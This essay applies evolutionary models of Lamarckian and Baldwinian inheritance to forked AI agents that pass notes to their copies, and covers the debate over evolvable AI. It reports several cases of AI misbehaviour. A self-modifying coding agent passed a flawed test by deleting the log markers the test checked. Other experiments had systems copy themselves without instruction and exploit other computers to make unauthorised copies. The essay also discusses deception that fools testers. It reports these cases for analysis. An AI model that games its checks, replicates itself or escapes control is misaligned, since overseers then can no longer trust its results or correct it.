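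Doing so slows the population's growth by an amount that follows from Rivoire and Leibler's formula. In an example with both variances still at 1 and no mutation, offspring take half their genotype from the parent's genotype and half from its phenotype (λ and ω both 0.5). The genotypes then scatter around the best value with a variance of 0.25, and the population multiplies by about 5.7% less per generation than one without feedback. After twelve generations it would be about half the size of the population without feedback. Rivoire and Leibler find the arrangement most like Weismann's in constant environments, and suggest that a barrier is useful only for traits under steady selection, such as those that depend on basic "housekeeping" genes.

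For an agent's notes, the uncorrelated case would be a contractor's agent that gets an unrelated job every day, with different software and a different client. Monday's note about the database would not help on Tuesday and might mislead the agent, so it would be better for the operator to start a fresh instance. The constant case would be an agent with a payroll job that never changes and instructions that already cover it fully. Further notes could only record accidents, such as the false lesson about deleting the cache folder, and making the notes read-only would keep these out.

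The constant case is easy to misapply because a long-run growth rate ignores the time it takes to reach the best value. The payroll agent already needed to start the database on its first Monday, but it had not yet discovered this. So a stable job is a reason to lock the notes only after they are correct.

The feedback in this model also differs from ordinary note-taking because it passes on random variation that selection has filtered, whereas an agent usually writes a note about something it observed. Rivoire and Leibler model observation in a separate version, where individuals receive an imperfect signal about the environment and either use it to adjust their own phenotype or write it into the genotype they transmit. The second, Lamarckian option gave faster growth when successive environments were strongly correlated, across all eight combinations of noise levels they tried. Their model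 leaves out the resources needed to record and transmit the signal.

Since different traits face different kinds of change, Rivoire and Leibler suggest that selection may favour several inheritance systems working in parallel. An operator could divide the payroll agent's memory in a similar way. Read-only instructions could state that the file stores salaries in pence. A note that the server is down this morning could last only as long as the conversation. Every fork could inherit this year's tax thresholds in a file that the forks can update when the thresholds change.

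## How much faster a population adapts when learning is inherited

A population of agents can improve through selection as well as through inherited notes. An operator who copies the best agents more often than the rest raises average performance even if no agent learns anything. Measuring what inherited learning adds requires separating its effect from that of selection.

### The Price equation

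The population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that makes this separation for a single generation:

```
change in mean trait = Cov(w, z) / W  +  E(w × d) / W
```

Here z is a parent's value for some trait, w is its number of offspring, and W is the average number of offspring per parent. d is the value its offspring start with minus the value the parent started with. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when parents with higher values leave more offspring, and E is the average over all parents. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes in transmission.

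Suppose half the agents in a population use one system prompt and succeed at 40% of their tasks, while the other half use another and succeed at 60%. The mean success rate is 50%. The operator then replaces the population with the same number of forks, copying each agent in proportion to its success rate. Of every 100 forks, 40 have the weaker prompt and 60 have the better one, so selection raises the mean by 2 percentage points, to 52%.

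Now suppose every agent also wrote a note during its run that raises its success rate by 0.05, but wrote it too late to affect how often the operator copied the agent. If the forks keep the note, they start at 0.45 or 0.65, and the mean is 0.57. Transmission has added 0.05, two and a half times as much as selection. If the operator withholds the note, d is zero and the mean stays at 0.52.

Selection works only while agents differ. Without the note, it would add about 0.018 in the next generation and less after that, and it could never raise the mean above 0.6. The note adds 0.05 once, and the transmission term then drops to zero if the forks learn nothing further. That term can also be negative. A false lesson that made every agent 0.03 worse would outweigh selection and bring the mean down to 0.49.

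The second term weights each parent by its number of offspring, so a lesson helps the population more when successful agents learn it. The note would have added 0.03 if only the agents with the better prompt had written it, because they leave 60% of the forks, and 0.02 if only the weaker agents had.

The Price equation divides a change into two parts once we know how many offspring each parent had and what those offspring inherited, but it doesn't predict either of these. Predicting change over many generations requires a model of how agents learn and reproduce.

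### A population whose environment has changed

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built such a model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. Each individual chooses between two actions. In every generation the environment favours one of them, and only the individuals that chose it reproduce. Offspring inherit a probability of choosing each action.

Suppose a company has two servers, A and B, and exactly one of them works on any given day. Server A works on 60% of days. Each morning, every agent picks a server, and each evening the operator deletes the agents that picked the wrong one and forks the rest. A lineage whose agents all pick A every day dies out the first time A fails, while a lineage whose agents are split between the servers always has survivors. Lo and Zhao show that a lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members picking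 A equals the probability that A works, which is 0.6.

They measure how badly adapted a lineage is by its growth regret, the average growth it loses in each generation compared with the best possible lineage:

```
regret = p × log(p / f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − f))
```

In this formula, p is the probability that A works, f is the share of the lineage that picks A, and log is the natural logarithm. The expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when f equals p. Near that point, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between f and p, so halving the gap cuts regret to about a quarter.

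The model begins just after the environment has changed. Server A used to work on 40% of days and now works on 60%. Most agents still pick A with probability 0.4, so their regret is 0.081, which means they multiply about 8% less per generation than they could. A small share of the population, q0 (one in 10,000 in the main example), already picks A with probability 0.6.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways for this population to adapt:

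- **Darwinian.** Both lineages keep the probabilities they started with. The population changes only because the adapted lineage multiplies faster.
- **Lamarckian.** Selection continues, but the badly adapted lineage also learns. In each generation it closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the new optimum, and its offspring start from there. In the example λ is 0.10. (This is a different λ from the one in Rivoire and Leibler's model.)
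- **Agent-directed.** Before it learns, the badly adapted lineage also produces variants of its behaviour. Each variant moves a random distance towards the new optimum, at most half of the way in the example. An external evaluator picks the best variant, and learning continues from that one.

The value of λ depends on how much agents learn and how much of that their forks receive. If agents learn enough to close a fifth of the gap and their forks receive half of what they learned, λ is 0.10. A full fork would receive everything, which would raise λ to 0.20.

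The average number of generations needed to reduce regret, over 200,000 simulated histories, was as follows.

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, one variant | Agent-directed, ten variants |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

### Why selection takes 145 generations and learning takes 22

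The Lamarckian figure is easy to work out by hand. With λ at 0.10, the gap shrinks to 90% of its previous size in each generation. Regret follows the square of the gap, so cutting regret to 1% means cutting the gap to about 10%:

```
0.9^t = 0.1
t = log(0.1) / log(0.9) = 21.9
```

The first whole generation past that point is the 22nd. Each generation multiplies the gap by (1 − λ) and regret by (1 − λ)², so in the long run the logarithm of regret falls by −2 log(1 − λ) per generation, or 0.211 in this example.

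The Darwinian figure depends on the ratio of adapted agents to badly adapted ones. On a day when A works, 60% of the adapted agents and 40% of the others survive, so the ratio rises by a factor of 1.5. When A fails, the ratio falls by the same factor. Since A works on six days in ten, the ratio rises six times and falls four times in an average ten generations, which is a net rise by a factor of 1.5 every five generations.

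The ratio of well adapted to badly adapted agents starts at 1 to 9,999. For regret to fall to 1%, the badly adapted agents must shrink to about a tenth of the population, which makes the ratio about 9 to 1. The ratio must therefore grow by a factor of about 90,000. Each net move multiplies it by 1.5, so this takes 29 net moves, since 28 would multiply it by only about 85,000. At five generations a move, the total is 145 generations, as in the simulations.

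The first 23 of those moves only bring the adapted agents up to half the population. So after 115 generations, regret is still about a quarter of its starting value, and the rest of the reduction happens over the remaining 30 generations. Lo and Zhao call the delay caused by rarity the seed penalty. Each tenfold decrease in q0 adds about 28 generations to the time selection needs, and selection never succeeds if q0 is zero. Learning needs about 22 generations even when no agent starts out adapted.

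The long-run rates are proportionally much closer together than 145 and 22 generations. Lo and Zhao use Δ (delta) for the adapted lineage's initial advantage in growth per generation, which equals the other lineage's initial regret of 0.081. The Darwinian rate is 2Δ, or 0.162, so the Lamarckian rate is only 30% higher. If half the agents had been adapted from the start, selection would have taken 30 generations to reach the same level of regret, and learning alone would have taken 16. Inherited learning would then be about twice as fast, compared with more than six times as fast in the published example. Most of the difference in that example arises because the right behaviour was so rare at the start.

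With only one variant, the evaluator has nothing to choose between, so the improvement from 22 generations to 6.2 doesn't come from searching. It comes from the variant itself, which on average closes a quarter of the gap to the optimum, while ordinary learning closes only a tenth. In effect, the model has added a second, larger learning step.

Choosing among ten variants instead of using just one cuts the time needed from 6.2 generations to 3.9. Twenty variants reduce it only to about 3.7, because no variant can close more than half of the gap. Lo and Zhao find that if each variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a generation of learning, using five variants minimizes the total resources needed in this example. For a much harder problem, in which a variant can close at most 0.5% of the gap, skipping the search takes fewer resources.

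### When slow learning holds a population back

Inherited learning has the higher long-run rate only if it is fast enough. Setting −2 log(1 − λ) above 2Δ gives Lo and Zhao's condition:

```
λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)
```

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.078, so a λ of 0.10 only just satisfies the condition. When λ is 0.01, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to reduce regret to 1%, which is 78 more than a population that learns nothing.

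This is possible because learning weakens selection. In the Darwinian population, badly adapted agents don't improve, so the adapted ones steadily replace them. In the slowly learning population, badly adapted agents improve a little each generation, so the adapted agents lose their advantage before they become common. The population then reaches the optimum only once the slow learners get there by themselves.

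The condition concerns only the long run, and a population that fails it can still be ahead for a while. With λ at 0.02, learning alone would reduce regret to 1% in 115 generations, compared with 145 for selection. Reaching 0.1% would take learning about 172 generations, compared with 160 for selection. Learning reduces regret slowly from the start, whereas selection has little effect while the better type is rare and then finishes quickly.

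### Mutation, experience and time

Lo and Zhao's model makes selection look slow because it leaves out mutation. In real Darwinian evolution, mutation could produce agents that pick A with probability 0.45 or 0.5, and these could spread while the best type was still rare. Hintze's models, which could mutate, went from poor copiers to good ones in 16 generations. On the other hand, Lo and Zhao's model includes a few individuals that already have exactly the right behaviour, which could make selection look faster than it would be in a real population that lacks them.

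Selection in the model is also weak, since one day's result improves the adapted agents' position by a factor of at most 1.5. The seed penalty would disappear if the operator could identify the one adapted agent among 10,000 and fork it 9,999 times, which doesn't require waiting for a generation to grow up as animal breeding does. The penalty applies when the operator can tell which agents are better only by watching them succeed slightly more often, which is likely for small improvements and unlikely for large ones.

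A larger problem is that learning in the model moves the lineage towards the new optimum in every generation, so the model has no false lessons like the payroll agent's habit of deleting the cache folder. Lo and Zhao say that their rule specifies the direction and speed of learning but not how individuals learn.

The assumption matters even for agents that never misinterpret what they see. If the agents had to learn how often A works from one observation a day, chance would make their early estimates poor, even if they kept a perfect tally and passed it on to their forks. Their regret would take about 600 days on average to fall to 1% of its starting value. Selection would be much faster, at 145 generations, because it only has to favour one of two existing behaviours, without estimating anything.

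The figure of 22 generations assumes that each generation learns from much more than its own survival. This is reasonable for many agents, which can read the server's maintenance schedule or complete hundreds of tasks before anyone forks them. It is less reasonable when feedback is rare, as it is for an agent that prepares a company's annual accounts and finds out once a year whether the tax office accepted them.

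The model also measures time in generations, not hours. If agents need an hour to learn their lessons and the operator needs five minutes to test and copy agents that learn nothing, 22 generations with learning take 22 hours, while 145 generations of selection alone take about 12. Lo and Zhao account for time only in the case where an agent tests its variants one after another, so each extra variant lengthens the generation. They don't consider that a generation with learning might take longer than one without. The comparison also assumes that each fork starts a new generation, which someone who regards forking as survival wouldn't accept.

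Inherited learning can therefore be much faster than selection under the stated conditions. These numbers are not measurements of AI agents, and the values of λ, Δ and q0 in the example are illustrative.

### Learning towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also consider what happens when agents learn towards the wrong value. The badly adapted lineage moves towards that value and the evaluator picks the variant closest to it, though selection still depends on which agents reproduce.

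Suppose the company's test assumes that server A works on 55% of days, when the real figure is 60%. The agents improve on the test exactly as fast as they would if it were correct. Their real regret falls from 0.081 to about 0.005, because 0.55 is much closer to 0.60 than 0.40 is. It then stops falling, and extra variants only bring the agents to 0.55 sooner.

The population can still recover, because the agents that pick A with probability 0.6 multiply slightly faster than the rest. But their advantage is now only 0.005 per generation, so starting from one in 10,000, they would need about 1,800 generations to make up half the population.

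Selection removes a large error sooner than a small one. If the test put the target at 0.30, learning would more than double the agents' regret, to 0.192, and the adapted agents would make up half the population after about 50 generations. A nearly correct test does much less harm per generation, but for far longer.

This recovery depends on two conditions that an operator could easily remove. First, some agents with the right behaviour must survive, because if every agent learns towards the mistaken target, selection has nothing better to favour. Second, selection must depend on real results. If an operator uses the mistaken test to decide which agents to fork, selection will also favour the wrong behaviour.

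In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, one agent was supposed to stop inventing the results of tools it had not used. According to Lo and Zhao, a descendant got a perfect score on a flawed test by removing the log markers that the test used to detect the problem. A system that copies agents according to such a score would favour that descendant.

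The model also defines the right behaviour as the one that reproduces best, so selection counts as correction. A real agent may spread because it is useful or because people find it hard to delete. Selection would favour the agent in either case, so selection would not necessarily correct the population's behaviour.

### Farmer and Belin's forecast

Researchers predicted that inherited learning would speed up the evolution of machines long before language-model agents existed. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would probably design a new class of organisms that could reproduce and evolve. They expected these organisms to have at least partial conscious control over their own reproduction, which would make their evolution partly Lamarckian and extremely rapid.

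Their main evidence was human culture, which they considered essentially Lamarckian. They wrote that in perhaps fifty thousand years culture had given people the ability to travel to the moon and to destroy life on the planet, while biological evolution had proceeded much more slowly. They argued that culture changes faster because people can pass on what they acquire and because people innovate by conscious design, whereas biological evolution relies on random variation.

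Farmer and Belin did not separate the effects of these two advantages, and we can't separate them by looking at the history of culture either. Culture also spreads between unrelated people and within a single generation. Lo and Zhao's model does have separate terms for inheritance and search, but the size of each is an assumption.

Farmer and Belin also used "Lamarckian" in an unusual way. In their version, a giraffe realises that longer necks would be good for its offspring and edits their genes accordingly, whereas in Lamarck's account the change happens automatically after the giraffe stretches its neck. Their version is closer to the genetic engineering that Brosius suggested than to an agent that writes down a lesson from its failures.

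They expected people to do the editing at first. In their view, cars already evolve this way, because engineers change the blueprints from one model to the next. As the machines became more intelligent, they would increasingly edit their own designs, and evolution would speed up again.

### Evolvable AI and the domestication argument

In the 2026 article *Evolvable AI*, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels make a more recent version of the forecast. They use the term "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from the environment without anyone choosing it.

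Researchers give Lamarckian inheritance as one of several reasons to expect AI to evolve faster than living things. They describe it as writing learned improvements back into a form that later systems inherit, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Their other reasons include merging models and borrowing code from public libraries, which they compare to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other bacteria. In HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Steels calls the potential speed "deeply alarming".

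Each of these removes a delay that animals face, which is good reason to expect some acceleration, but none of them gives a rate. In Lo and Zhao's terms, they suggest that λ is above zero and that search is possible. A population with a low λ can still adapt more slowly than one without inherited learning.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry accepts that AI systems can evolve and that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but he considers today's AI domesticated. Developers decide which systems to copy and which to discard, and they favour obedient and helpful ones, much as breeders favour tame animals. He argues that a system would become selfish only if it went feral, reproducing by itself over many generations with nobody choosing which copies survive.

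Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the ecosystem scenario because its agents improve themselves in an open-ended way. Boudry, by contrast, points out that people wrote the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring. He is right that people do the selecting, but the agent that removed the log markers shows that people can control the test and still get behaviour they did not want.

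Müller and colleagues object to the comparison with farm animals because breeders selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, which don't help an animal escape, while developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it escape. Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. The chess example is weak evidence about agents, because a chess program can only make moves on a board, while a coding agent can run commands and use a network.

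They also disagree about systems that anyone can download, copy and modify. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than breeding, because many users with different aims influence which versions spread. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops without a central plan. On this view, someone who selects AI for deception is still a breeder, and the resulting harm comes from that person's intentions.

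Boudry also sent a short version of his argument to the journal that had published the original article. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defended their position on four main points:

- When the possible harm includes the collapse of human society, governments should act without waiting for scientific certainty.
- Breeding can go wrong even under human control. Breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and such tests may miss failures that are rare and catastrophic.
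- Deception, whether it comes from training or from evolution, would give a system influence over people that it could use to gain further abilities, including reproduction with heritable variation.
- Experiments have already shown AI systems copying themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, and making unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. The authors say that these abilities did not evolve but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

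Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that until recently all breeders judged by appearance and behaviour, since they knew nothing about genes. That is true, but it doesn't address the point about rare failures. A breeder who overlooks a one-in-a-million defect loses one dog, whereas a developer may run millions of copies of the same system.

Boudry's answer on deception is stronger. An animal's deceptive traits spread because they help the animal survive and reproduce. A language model's deceptive reply normally has no effect on whether anyone copies the model, so he regards it as an imitation of the deceptive people in the training text. In the earlier essay he adds that developers who notice deceptive behaviour retrain the model, so selection acts against it. But this depends on developers noticing, since a system that successfully deceived its testers would be copied because of that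 deception.

Boudry also objects that the precautionary argument ignores what people lose when they delay a useful technology, as he thinks they did with nuclear energy. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The practical disagreement is mostly about how close uncontrolled evolution is. The replication experiments make it harder to call that possibility remote, but they show only that an agent can make a copy, not that copies survive, vary and compete for many generations without human help.

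Domestication changes what AI agents adapt to but has little effect on how fast they adapt. The number of generations needed would depend on λ and the strength of selection, whoever does the selecting. A breeder can fork the best agents every hour and let them keep their notes, so domesticated evolution could be very fast. Domesticated agents adapt to the tests that people write, including any mistakes in the tests, while wild agents would adapt to whatever helps them spread.

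Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurements. They would assess whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories and tools persist from one instance to the next, how these vary, what selects among them, and what the system can reach through browsers, command lines or cloud services. They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records that cover memory and tool libraries as well as models.

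Such records could help replace the invented numbers in the Price equation with real ones. If an operator recorded how well each agent performed at the start, how many forks it left, and how well those forks performed before learning anything new, the equation would show how much selection and transmission each contributed.

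## What simulated evolution shows about inheriting what was learned

In Lo and Zhao's model, every learning lineage moves a fixed fraction closer to the right behaviour in each generation. In simulated evolution, individuals must find that behaviour by trial and error, and some fail. Researchers can run the same population twice, once with offspring that inherit what their parents learned and once with offspring that don't. Most of the individuals in these experiments are simulated robots or strings of digits, and none is a language-model agent. They usually inherit the settings of a controller, not text.

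The results are easy to misread because researchers use "Darwinian" to mean two things. In most of the robot experiments, individuals in a Darwinian population learn during their lives but don't pass on what they learned. In other studies, Darwinian individuals don't learn at all, and researchers call a population Baldwinian if its members learn without passing on what they learned. If a Lamarckian population outperforms one that can't learn, the advantage may come from learning itself rather than from inheriting what was learned.

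### The Baldwin effect

In 1896 the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning can affect evolution even if offspring inherit nothing their parents learned. An animal that can learn a useful behaviour is more likely to survive and have offspring, which inherit its capacity to learn. Offspring that need less learning do better still. Over many generations, a behaviour that animals once had to learn may become innate.

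*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated evolution on a task designed to be almost impossible for evolution alone. Each organism had 20 genes, which set 20 connections in a simple brain. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations was useful, and a brain with 19 correct connections was no better than one with none. Selection therefore had no small improvements to build on. A population of 1,000 organisms that could not learn would test at most 1,000 combinations per generation, so it would need roughly 1,000 generations to find the right one. The organism that had it would then mate with one that did not, and their offspring would probably lack the combination.

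In the learning population, each gene could be right, wrong or learnable. At the start about half the genes were learnable, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. Each organism had 1,000 tries during its life at guessing the settings of its learnable connections. A single wrong gene made success impossible. But an organism with ten right genes and ten learnable ones had only 1,024 combinations to choose from, which gave it about a 62% chance of finding the right one. Organisms that found it sooner had more offspring:

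```
relative number of offspring = 1 + 19 × (tries left) / 1,000
```

An organism that succeeded on its 400th try had 600 left, so it could expect 12.4 times as many offspring as one that never succeeded. It passed on its genes unchanged, with the learnable ones still learnable. Even so, the wrong genes died out and the right ones spread, because organisms with more right genes had less to guess.

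Many learnable genes remained because there was little pressure to replace them. Under the formula, an organism with five of them needs about 32 tries on average, which reduces its offspring by only about 3%. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that Hinton and Nowlan's simulation showed only that selection easily favours the ability to learn, not that a learned behaviour had become innate.

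The learning population could also make far more guesses, up to a million per generation, which is almost as many as there are combinations. Organisms that cannot learn make only one guess each. Learning made evolution much faster per generation, but not necessarily per guess. This matters for AI agents because each attempt may take minutes and cost a good deal of money.

The Baldwin effect could still occur among forks that receive no notes. Suppose an operator deletes every agent's memory, forks the agents that solved their tasks fastest, and makes small random changes to the forks' system prompts. Prompts that leave agents less to discover would spread, even though no fork would inherit anything its parent had discovered.

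### When inheriting the answer is worse than learning it again

Lamarckian inheritance doesn't always do better, even though it saves offspring the work of learning what their parents knew, as Whitley, Gordon and Mathias (1994) showed in *Lamarckian evolution, the Baldwin effect and function optimization*. They studied genetic algorithms, programs that evolve a population of candidate solutions by copying the better ones with changes. Before scoring a candidate, the program can try small alterations to it and keep those that help, which is a simple form of learning. In the Lamarckian version, offspring start from the improved candidate. In the Baldwinian version, the candidate's score reflects the improvement, but its offspring start from the original.

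Whitley and his co-authors found problems on which the Lamarckian version and a version without learning settled on the same inferior solution, while the Baldwinian version found the best one. The Baldwinian version sometimes won even when it used the same method of local improvement as the Lamarckian version, so a better way of learning does not explain those wins.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose candidates are positions on a line from 0 to 12, with a hill of height 8 at position 3, a hill of height 10 at position 10, and the lowest point between them at 6. Learning takes each candidate to the top of the hill it starts on, and mutation moves a child up to two steps from the position it inherits. A parent that starts at 5 climbs to 3. Its Lamarckian child inherits 3, starts between 1 and 5, and climbs back to 3. All its descendants do the same. A Baldwinian child inherits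 5, so it may start at 7 and climb the higher hill.

Inherited text can trap a fork in much the same way. The payroll agent's command for extending the database's time limit stops the error message, so a fork that inherits it has little reason to ask why the database is slow. A fresh instance would see the error and might find the cause. But unlike a position on a line, a fork can read the note, suspect that it is only a workaround, and look further.

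Despite these cases, learning can still help evolution. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (2026) compares Darwinian, Lamarckian and Baldwinian evolution on problems about networks of linked points, and reports that adding either kind of learning gives much better results than Darwinian evolution alone.

### Robots that inherit their parents' controllers

The clearest evidence for Lamarckian inheritance comes from simulated robots that evolve their bodies as well as their brains. Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023), in *Lamarck's Revenge*, built each robot from at most ten modules, such as bricks and motorised hinges. A network of oscillators moved the hinges, and learning adjusted the network's connection strengths. Each robot had to reach two target points in order within 40 seconds.

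Luo and colleagues ran the Lamarckian and Darwinian systems 20 times each. Each run started with 50 robots and added 25 offspring in each of 30 generations, and every robot had 280 practice trials. In the Lamarckian system, the program wrote the learned connection strengths into the robot's genotype before it reproduced. In the Darwinian system, the genotype kept the strengths the robot was born with. The two systems were otherwise the same.

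Average fitness in the final population was about 25% higher with Lamarckian inheritance than with Darwinian inheritance. The Lamarckian population reached the Darwinian population's final level by about generation 14, in roughly half as many trials. This comparison is fairer than Hinton and Nowlan's because both populations learned and had the same amount of practice.

Luo and colleagues also tested the robots before any practice. In all but a few early generations, Lamarckian newborns did better than Darwinian ones. The inherited settings could instead have been useless at birth and served only as a good starting point for learning.

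The benefit depended partly on the child having a body like its parent's. The genotype listed connection strengths by position, and each robot used only the entries for the places where it had a hinge. A child with a hinge in a new place therefore used settings that its parent had never practised with. In both systems, offspring that resembled their fitter parent tended to do better, and the link was stronger in the Lamarckian system. Bodies in the Lamarckian population also became alike sooner. Luo and colleagues interpret this as faster convergence on good bodies, but the loss of variety could hurt if the robots later needed a new kind of body. A later robot study, *Limits of Lamarckian evolution under pressure of morphological novelty* (2026), concerns such a case. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2026) cites research of this kind as finding that inheritance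 helps less when there is pressure for new body forms.

An agent's closest equivalent to a body is its model and tools. A fork normally keeps both, which should help it use what it inherits. Text is also less tied to a particular body than a connection strength is. Any agent that reads English can understand "start the database first", whereas a setting for a hinge is useless to a robot without that hinge. But a note to use a particular tool doesn't help an agent that lacks it.

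Luo's program wrote back all the connection strengths that practice had changed, but an agent's notes contain only what it chose to write down. If its forks inherit only those notes, they may gain less than the robots did from the same amount of learning.

### Inheriting part of a network

Passing on less can be an advantage when offspring face a different task. In *Genes in Intelligent Agents*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023) simulated four-legged robots crossing ground covered with steps, bumps, hills or rubble. A six-layer neural network controlled each robot's movements. After 50 practice runs, the robots competed in groups of three, and fragments of the winners' networks, called "learngenes", went into a pool. Each newborn took a learngene from the pool and started with random settings in the rest of its network.

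The experiment did not fix in advance which layers the robots would inherit, and over 100 generations, inheriting the last two layers worked best. Newborns with these inherited layers made small, cautious movements towards the finishing line before any practice of their own, while robots with entirely random settings thrashed about. The newborns with inherited layers also learned faster than robots that started from scratch, both on the four familiar kinds of ground and on four new ones.

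Feng and colleagues then compared robots that inherited only the last two layers with robots that inherited a whole network trained on all four familiar obstacles. The robots with whole networks started well on new obstacles, but the inherited network later held them back, and on two of the obstacles they ended up behind robots that had started from scratch. Training the network for longer beforehand sometimes made this worse. According to Feng and colleagues, the whole network included behavior specific to the familiar obstacles, while the last two layers held what the tasks had in common and left the robot free to learn the rest.

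This is weaker evidence for Lamarckian inheritance than Luo's experiment. The learngenes came from 250,000 practice runs (100 generations of 50 robots, with 50 runs each), while robots that started from scratch had no earlier practice. Feng and colleagues also did not compare the learngenes with fragments that evolved by selection alone, so the results do not separate the two terms of the Price equation.

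The comparison with whole networks still suggests that a few general notes could help a fork more on a new job than its parent's entire conversation, which is full of details about the old one. But the simulated evolution had 100 generations to identify which layers to pass on, whereas an agent has to judge which of its notes are general when it writes them.

### When learning has a price

In Luo's experiment, practice took computing time but did not reduce a robot's chances of reproducing. In *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (Thomsen and Rasmussen, 2023), learning used up the same resources that individuals needed to reproduce.

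Each individual was a string of ten binary digits, and so was the environment. At every step, an individual gathered resources in proportion to the number of its digits that matched the environment's. When it had 10 units, it reproduced and shared them equally with its offspring, which replaced a random member of the population. Individuals that could learn sometimes used 0.1 units to switch a random digit, and switched it back if they then gathered less.

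Thomsen and Rasmussen compared three types of individual. Darwinian individuals did not learn, and copied their strings with errors in about 1% of digits. Baldwinian individuals learned but passed on the strings they were born with, also with errors. Lamarckian individuals passed on their strings as changed by learning, with no errors. Learning therefore had the same drawbacks for the last two types, while the Darwinian type had neither the drawbacks nor the benefits.

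In a constant environment, the Lamarckian population improved fastest, and all its members matched perfectly after about 500 steps. It stayed ahead even when learning required many more units. The other two types adapted faster only when a single attempt required 9 units, almost as many as the 10 needed to divide.

Thomsen and Rasmussen also scrambled the environment every 100 steps and raised the amount needed to divide to 50 units. The average results of 20 simulations were:

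| Population | Match during life | Match of the inherited string |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Lamarckian | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Baldwinian | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Darwinian | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Random strings would score 0.50, so the Darwinian population had hardly adapted. The Lamarckian population scored 0.15 higher than the Darwinian one, but the Baldwinian population, whose members learned but did not inherit what their parents had learned, also scored 0.08 higher. Comparing only the Lamarckian and Darwinian populations would therefore have made inheritance look about twice as valuable as it was. Even the difference between the Lamarckian and Baldwinian populations is not due only to inherited learning, because Lamarckian individuals also copied themselves without errors.

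When the types competed directly, the outcome also depended on the resources each needed to reproduce. Thomsen and Rasmussen reasoned that an organism that can record what it learned needs more machinery, which it has to copy when it reproduces. In a constant environment, the Lamarckian type usually won unless it needed more than about three times as many resources as the Darwinian type. In a rapidly changing environment, it could lose if it needed about 1.4 times as many.

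Inherited memory burdens a fork differently. Copying a file takes almost no computation, but the model has to process the inherited text with every request, even if it is irrelevant to the task. A fork's learning is also less reliable than that of Thomsen and Rasmussen's individuals, who saw at once whether a change had raised their income and so had little chance to record a false lesson like the one about the cache folder.

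### Conflicting and unpredictable changes

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether Lamarckian inheritance helps in a changing environment. In a 1999 experiment by Sasaki and Tokoro, food could change from nutritious to poisonous, and populations adapted better when they inherited less of what their parents had learned. In 2025, Luo and colleagues moved robots from flat to rugged ground and found that the Lamarckian population adapted sooner.

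de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, explain the disagreement by two properties of the change. A change is conflicting if the old behaviour does harm in the new environment. It is predictable if the individual has some way to tell which behaviour it now needs. A robot that can walk on one kind of rugged ground can usually manage another, but an animal that has learned to eat a food that is now poisonous would be better off having learned nothing.

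The test used simulated soft robots made of up to 25 blocks, some of which could stretch and shrink to move the robot. Each population had 100 robots and ran for 100 generations, with 20 runs per condition. Robots learned by one of two methods. Bayesian optimisation tries varied settings and uses the results to choose which to try next, while reinforcement learning gradually adjusts one set of settings to increase the reward.

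Every robot had 50 learning trials, whether its population was Lamarckian or Darwinian. A Lamarckian robot that learned by Bayesian optimisation had to use eight of them to retest its parent's best settings, so inheritance did not give it extra practice. Darwinian robots inherited the settings their parents were born with, plus small mutations.

| Effect of the parent's behaviour | The robot can tell what it needs | The robot cannot tell |
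| :- | :- | :- |
| Still useful | Unchanging rugged ground: Lamarckian better | Changing rugged ground: Lamarckian better |
| Harmful | Goal reverses, with a sensor: Lamarckian better | Goal reverses, without a sensor: Darwinian better |

On rugged ground, Lamarckian inheritance helped at every rate of change tested, but most when the ground stayed the same. In the other task, robots had to travel as far as possible along flat ground, and the goal switched between left and right every generation. A child that moved exactly as its parent had learned to would travel just as far in the wrong direction. Here the Darwinian populations did better than the Lamarckian ones with both learning methods. The Lamarckian robots that used reinforcement learning did worst, because this method builds on the inherited settings, while Bayesian optimisation explores more widely and can move away from them.

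De Bruin and colleagues then added a single input indicating which way the robot should go. This made no difference to the Darwinian populations, but Lamarckian inheritance became the better system again, and the robots that had done worst now did best. Inherited settings still transferred badly for the first few generations, until the robots had learned to use the input to move in either direction.

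These results fit the claim that Lamarckian inheritance does worse only when changes are both conflicting and unpredictable, but the claim rests on one conflicting task, which was unusually unfavourable to inheritance. The goal reversed every generation, so each child's parent had practised in the wrong direction. If the direction had been random, half the children would have inherited the right habit.

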